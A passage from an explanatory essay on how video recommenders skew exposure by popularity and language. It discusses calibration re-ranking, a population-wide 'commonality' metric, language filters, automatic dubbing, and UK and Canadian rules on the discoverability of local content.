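where $\hat f(x)$ estimates how far the recommendations are above or below that person's taste. People who get too many hits are moved towards obscure items, and people who get too few are moved towards hits. The recommender does not need retraining.

Schirmer and colleagues tested this on check-ins in Tokyo, two sets of film ratings and a set of beer reviews. They used the strongest adjustment that lowered a standard measure of accuracy by no more than 10%. The "uniform" column shows the results of pushing everyone towards obscure items by the same amount.

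| Data | Change in error, tailored | Change in average popularity (log scale), tailored | Change in error, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare, Tokyo | −4% | +1% | +143% |
| MovieLens-1M | −16% | 0% | +106% |
| MovieLens-20M | −9% | 0% | −10% |
| RateBeer | −9% | +4% | Worse |

The uniform push did poorly on the films and beers because the original recommender was already suggesting items slightly less popular, on average, than people's own choices. Pushing everyone further towards obscurity mostly made the match worse. The tailored method left average popularity nearly unchanged because it gave some people more hits and others fewer. That suits viewers, but makers of obscure videos get little extra exposure overall.

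Schirmer and colleagues did not test languages, and there is good reason to doubt that correcting the skew towards popular items would also correct the skew between languages. In the simulation of Last.fm listening, the recommender that best preserved people's taste for popularity was among the worst at preserving their mix of countries. Counting popularity across a whole platform could also cause new errors. In the town, a B hit watched by all 600 people who understand it still looks obscure beside an A video with 1,090 views. A viewer who loves B hits would seem to have obscure tastes, and the system might recommend little-known A videos. Counting popularity separately within each language would avoid this mistake.

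The same technique might work with a direction for language instead of popularity. Schirmer and colleagues suggest also using it to adjust exposure to minority content, but they warn that steering works only if suitable items lie near the user's position in the model. If a model places few Kyrgyz cartoons near a child who likes cartoons, steering would surface few of them.

### Sharing a culture across a whole population

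All these methods treat each person separately. If a child has watched only Russian videos, perfect calibration will recommend only Russian videos. Ferraro and colleagues' commonality metric instead measures how familiar a whole population becomes with chosen works. They took the idea from public broadcasting, which aims to give everyone some shared experiences.

They estimate a person's familiarity with a category $g$ from the share of its works that the person meets while going down a recommended list. They then multiply across users:

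$$C_g=\prod_{u}\sum_{k}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}R(\pi_u,k,g)$$

$R(\pi_u,k,g)$ is the share of the category's works among the first $k$ items in user $u$'s list, $\pi_u$, and $\gamma$ sets how far down the list people tend to read.

Because commonality multiplies familiarity across viewers, it is sensitive to anyone being left out. Suppose editors choose ten Kyrgyz films. One service introduces each of two viewers to five of them, and another introduces one viewer to nine and the other to one. Average familiarity is 50% in both cases, but commonality is 0.25 for the even service and 0.09 for the uneven one. If either viewer was introduced to none of the films, commonality would be zero. Measures of personal relevance usually take an average, so a very good list for one person can make up for a bad one for another. They also give credit for a film only when that person is likely to want it, while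 commonality doesn't depend on individual taste.

To raise commonality, Ferraro and colleagues filled each place in a recommendation list with either the next personalised item, with probability $p$, or the next item from the editors' categories. Lowering $p$ increased commonality and gradually reduced accuracy, so a service can choose how much accuracy to give up for more commonality.

Commonality measures what a service recommends, not what anyone watches or understands. A Kyrgyz film recommended to a child who speaks only Russian raises the score even if the child skips it. The recommendation may still be worth making, since a parent could want the child to have this chance to hear Kyrgyz. But a broadcaster that optimized only for commonality could score well even if its audience had stopped watching.

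### Letting viewers choose a language

A language filter would be the most direct remedy for a family that wants only Kyrgyz videos. It would work whatever the cause of the skew, without imposing anything on other viewers. YouTube has a preferred-language menu, but the company says it doesn't change recommendations.

A filter needs reliable language labels. If a platform recognised only 80% of its Kyrgyz videos, the filter would hide the other fifth from the viewers who most want to see them. Wordless cartoons would need a separate rule. An all-or-nothing filter would be too strict for bilingual viewers, who would be better served by a setting such as "at least half in Kyrgyz". The platform could apply this setting with the re-ranking method above, using the viewer's stated wish as the target instead of the viewing history.

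Separate profiles for each language would keep viewing in one from affecting recommendations in the other. The audit's Kyrgyz child personas in effect had such profiles, with ten Kyrgyz videos in each, and their recommendations still drifted away from Kyrgyz. Escher and colleagues acknowledged that more videos might have produced stronger personalisation, but cited earlier work that found strong effects after only three. A separate profile would probably need a filter as well, and it could even do harm in homes where a parent's Kyrgyz viewing on a shared device helps the child.

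Automatic dubbing can narrow the gap in audience size, because makers who work in small languages have far more potential viewers to gain from it. In the town, 600 people understand a B video. With an added soundtrack in A, it could reach all 1,000 residents and the 10,000 A speakers abroad, about 18 times as many people. An A video already has 10,900 potential viewers, so adding a soundtrack in B adds only 100.

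Their actual gain depends on ranking. The A video has a long viewing record, and if a dubbed soundtrack shares that record, the video enters B as an established hit. It can then compete for the 100 people who understand only B and who previously watched only B videos. The B video has at most a few dozen views when it enters a market of 11,000 people, where it has to compete with every hit in A. The largest channels could therefore gain more unless the platform also gives newly dubbed videos a trial with their new audience. PPC Land's figure of more than six million daily viewers for YouTube's automatic dubs does not show whether they do, because it isn't broken down by channel.

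Dubbing can also help a language without helping the people who make videos in it. A Russian cartoon dubbed into Kyrgyz lets a child hear Kyrgyz, but the views and income go to a Russian studio. A Kyrgyz cartoon dubbed into Russian can reach a larger audience, but that audience doesn't hear Kyrgyz. Parents in Bishkek might welcome dubbing into Kyrgyz, while Kyrgyz video makers would prefer to have their own work dubbed into Russian.

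### Rules on discoverability and prominence

In 2026, the UK government was considering rules that would help people on YouTube and TikTok find news by the BBC, ITV, Channel 4, Channel 5 and other public service broadcasters, according to the Android Authority article *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* (Sood, 2026). The proposal was open for public consultation until 31 August 2026, after which the government was to decide whether to go ahead.

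The proposal is about trusted news, especially during elections and emergencies, and the four broadcasters it names work mainly in English. It would therefore do little for smaller languages, but it raises the same question of whether a public goal can override a prediction of what someone will watch.

Canada's Online Streaming Act, which became law in 2023, allows the broadcasting regulator to set requirements on the discoverability of Canadian programmes, although the regulator can't demand a specific algorithm. A requirement based only on nationality could be met with Canadian works in English. Quebec's Bill 109, introduced in May 2025, is aimed at French-language works.

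YouTube objects that the UK proposal might force it to promote certain broadcasters regardless of what its system predicts viewers want. According to Sood, the company emailed video makers to warn them and argued that its home page could feel less personal. A required item takes the place of another, and the loss to viewers depends on how much less they like it than the item it replaces. In the ten-video example, replacing two of the five recommendations reduced expected watches by less than 4%, because the replacements were nearly as appealing. A bulletin that nobody wants would reduce them more. Video makers can lose their place entirely, which helps explain why YouTube appealed to them.

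During the debate over the Canadian law, YouTube also argued that promotion could harm the works it was meant to help. If viewers ignore a video promoted under the law, the system may rate it lower and recommend it less elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 interested people see a Canadian video and 100 watch it. A rule then puts it in front of 9,000 others, and only 180 of them watch. Its overall watch rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and a system that used this overall rate to rank the video abroad would place it much lower.

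The harm is possible, but it would depend on YouTube's own design. The company could leave required showings out of its training data, or make separate predictions for different groups of viewers. Regulators could also let platforms choose which local works to show each person, so that a teenager who likes comedy gets local comedy.

The test by Su and colleagues suggests that reserving exposure for a video need not harm it. The programme withdrew that exposure once a video had enough positive reactions, and many more videos than usual still went on to do well. But the programme picked videos similar to ones each user had already watched. A legal quota that ignored viewers' interests, or the languages they understand, would carry much more of the risk YouTube described.
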